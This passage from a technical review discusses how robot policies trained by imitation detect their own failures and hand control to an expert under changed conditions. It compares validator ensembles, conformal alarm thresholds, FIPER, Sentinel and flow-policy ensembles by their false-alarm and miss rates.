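Because each handover was permanent, the expert may have done most of the task in cases where much of the gap closed. Choosing validators carefully also mattered less than the theory might suggest. It clearly helped with the pendulum, where randomly drawn validators left 27% of the gap open at the same 5% limit. On the other four tasks, random validators and an ordinary ensemble rule did about as well.

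Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. On the walking task, validators that were retrained copies of π₀ closed only 16% of the gap, while those trained to disagree with π₀ on the new recordings closed 51%. In one setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded situation, so all the copies learned that action and never disagreed. Ensembles have the same weakness elsewhere, and SeqRejectron got around it by using the recordings from the new conditions.

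#### What stopping leaves unsolved

Recordings of an expert in the new conditions may not exist before anyone uses the system there. Even if they do, the first guarantee limits how often the learner stops in the original conditions, not in the new ones. If the new conditions are different enough, the learner may stop in nearly every attempt.

Stopping can also come too late. After a single shove at the start of the walking task, handovers closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked much like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late led to worse scores than not handing over at all, because the expert could not recover from the position it received. The guarantee on cost covers only the period before the learner stops, so it does not distinguish a car that stops safely in a lay-by from one that stops in the fast lane. Goel and colleagues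 also analyse handovers, but they assume the expert can take over at any moment and at no cost.

### Failure detectors on real robots

On real robots, researchers usually test a gate as a failure detector. They let the robot finish without handing over control, then check whether the alarm matched the outcome. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failed attempts that did not. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two, so random alarms score 50%.

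Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They set alarm thresholds from successful attempts under familiar conditions, with a conformal guarantee of at most 5% false alarms as long as conditions stayed the same. They then changed the folding task by starting with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it, and the success rate fell from 96% to 58%. In the wiping task, they had the robot use a green towel.

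Under the new conditions, most detectors got worse, and in some cases the false-alarm rate came close to 100%. At that rate, balanced accuracy is at most about 50%, even if the detector catches every failure. The robots' successful attempts had become slow and jerky, which raised their scores above the old threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest that such attempts should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot handling something fragile, but an operator who must respond to every attempt gains little from the gate.

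Setting a new threshold from successful attempts in each set of conditions helped, but it requires the robot to work in the new conditions before it has a usable gate. In simulation, where the change was a camera raised by 10 centimetres, the old thresholds still worked well. On the real robots, balanced accuracy averaged about 74% when the best detector was chosen for each case. A designer who had to pick one detector in advance would probably do worse.

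#### Requiring two signals

A robot can often handle a situation that looks new, so an alarm based on novelty alone gives many false warnings. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are highly uncertain, with both signals staying high over a short period. Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods the researchers compared it with.

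Requiring both signals can only make alarms rarer, so it can reduce false alarms but also increase misses. Suppose each signal alone flags 30% of successful attempts and 80% of failed ones. If the two are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms from 30% to 9% but raises misses from 20% to 36%. FIPER would also miss a mistake that the robot makes confidently, such as running past the coin.

Raising an alarm when either signal is high has the opposite effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors this way. One looks for erratic changes in the robot's planned actions. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, so it could catch a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing. According to the paper, combining the detectors may raise the risk of false alarms, and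 Sentinel has no formal guarantee of catching failures and detects them only as they happen.

#### A small ensemble under shift

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measured how much two large robot policies disagreed while turning random noise into a movement. A robot arm tried to place a bowl on a plate, stack bowls or put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background, and succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts. The researchers set the threshold for disagreement from 10 successful attempts per task without the extra objects.

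Balanced accuracy was 73% with two policies and 78% with four. Each decision took about one and a half times as long with two policies as with one, and two and a half times as long with four. The two-policy ensemble had a false-alarm rate of 19%, compared with 42% and 46% for two detectors that checked only for unfamiliar observations.

Those figures imply that the ensemble missed somewhat more than a third of the failures. At that rate, a gate on the real arm would have interrupted about 16 of the 85 successful attempts and failed to interrupt about 23 of the 67 failures. It would have caused far fewer needless interruptions than a novelty detector, but someone would still have had to watch the robot.

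The ensemble was less accurate at detecting failures when conditions had not changed. Its balanced accuracy was 64% on a simulated pushing task with no shift, where the policy usually failed, and 79% on simulated household tasks with changes to the camera, lighting or layout. Disagreement between policies seems better at detecting failures caused by unfamiliar surroundings than failures at a task the robot hasn't mastered. Both policies began as copies of the same pretrained model, so they could share mistakes from that training.

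*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also sets its alarm threshold from successful attempts. This avoids collecting failures, which would be unacceptable in surgery. But like conformal calibration, it does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

### When the human data do not cover the new conditions

The changes that caused problems for Xu and colleagues' robots were also rare or absent in the human demonstrations. Fewer than about 15% of the folding demonstrations began with a crumpled towel, and none included the spatula. The wiping demonstrations used only white and grey towels. A gate that opened in these situations would have left the robot with little or no recorded behaviour to copy. A cloned policy would still produce an action for a green towel, but it would be extrapolating, as the robot was.

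A live person may do better, but the simulated tests did not check this, because their experts were already prepared for the changed conditions. Trinh and colleagues trained their expert on the levels with the moved coin. Danesh and colleagues used experts that had either trained on the test tasks or followed rules written for them, and Goel and colleagues trained theirs under both sets of conditions. The tests therefore show only how well gates choose when to ask a competent expert, and a real operator may be as new to a situation as the robot is.

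Designers can use the same uncertainty score to decide which new demonstrations to collect. Römer and colleagues did this for three real tasks. They chose tasks at random, giving higher probability to those on which their ensemble disagreed more, because always choosing the most uncertain case can waste effort on a few unusual ones. After 150 new demonstrations, the robot's average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative selection method. The method scores each case from its opening scene, so it may miss tasks that look easy but involve difficult contact between objects.

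Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, adapt the policy to new conditions without asking a person. They add recordings from novices, weaker experts or earlier training runs to the expert demonstrations, so that the policy trains on a wider range of situations. A separate network estimates how expert-like each recorded action is, and the policy gives more weight to actions with high scores. When the system detects a shift during use, it scores the robot's own recent experience the same way and trains on that. In simulations with added noise, the method performed better than the alternatives they tested. But the network learned to recognise expert behaviour from the original demonstrations, so it may give a low score to an action that is right in the new conditions but that the experts never had reason to take.
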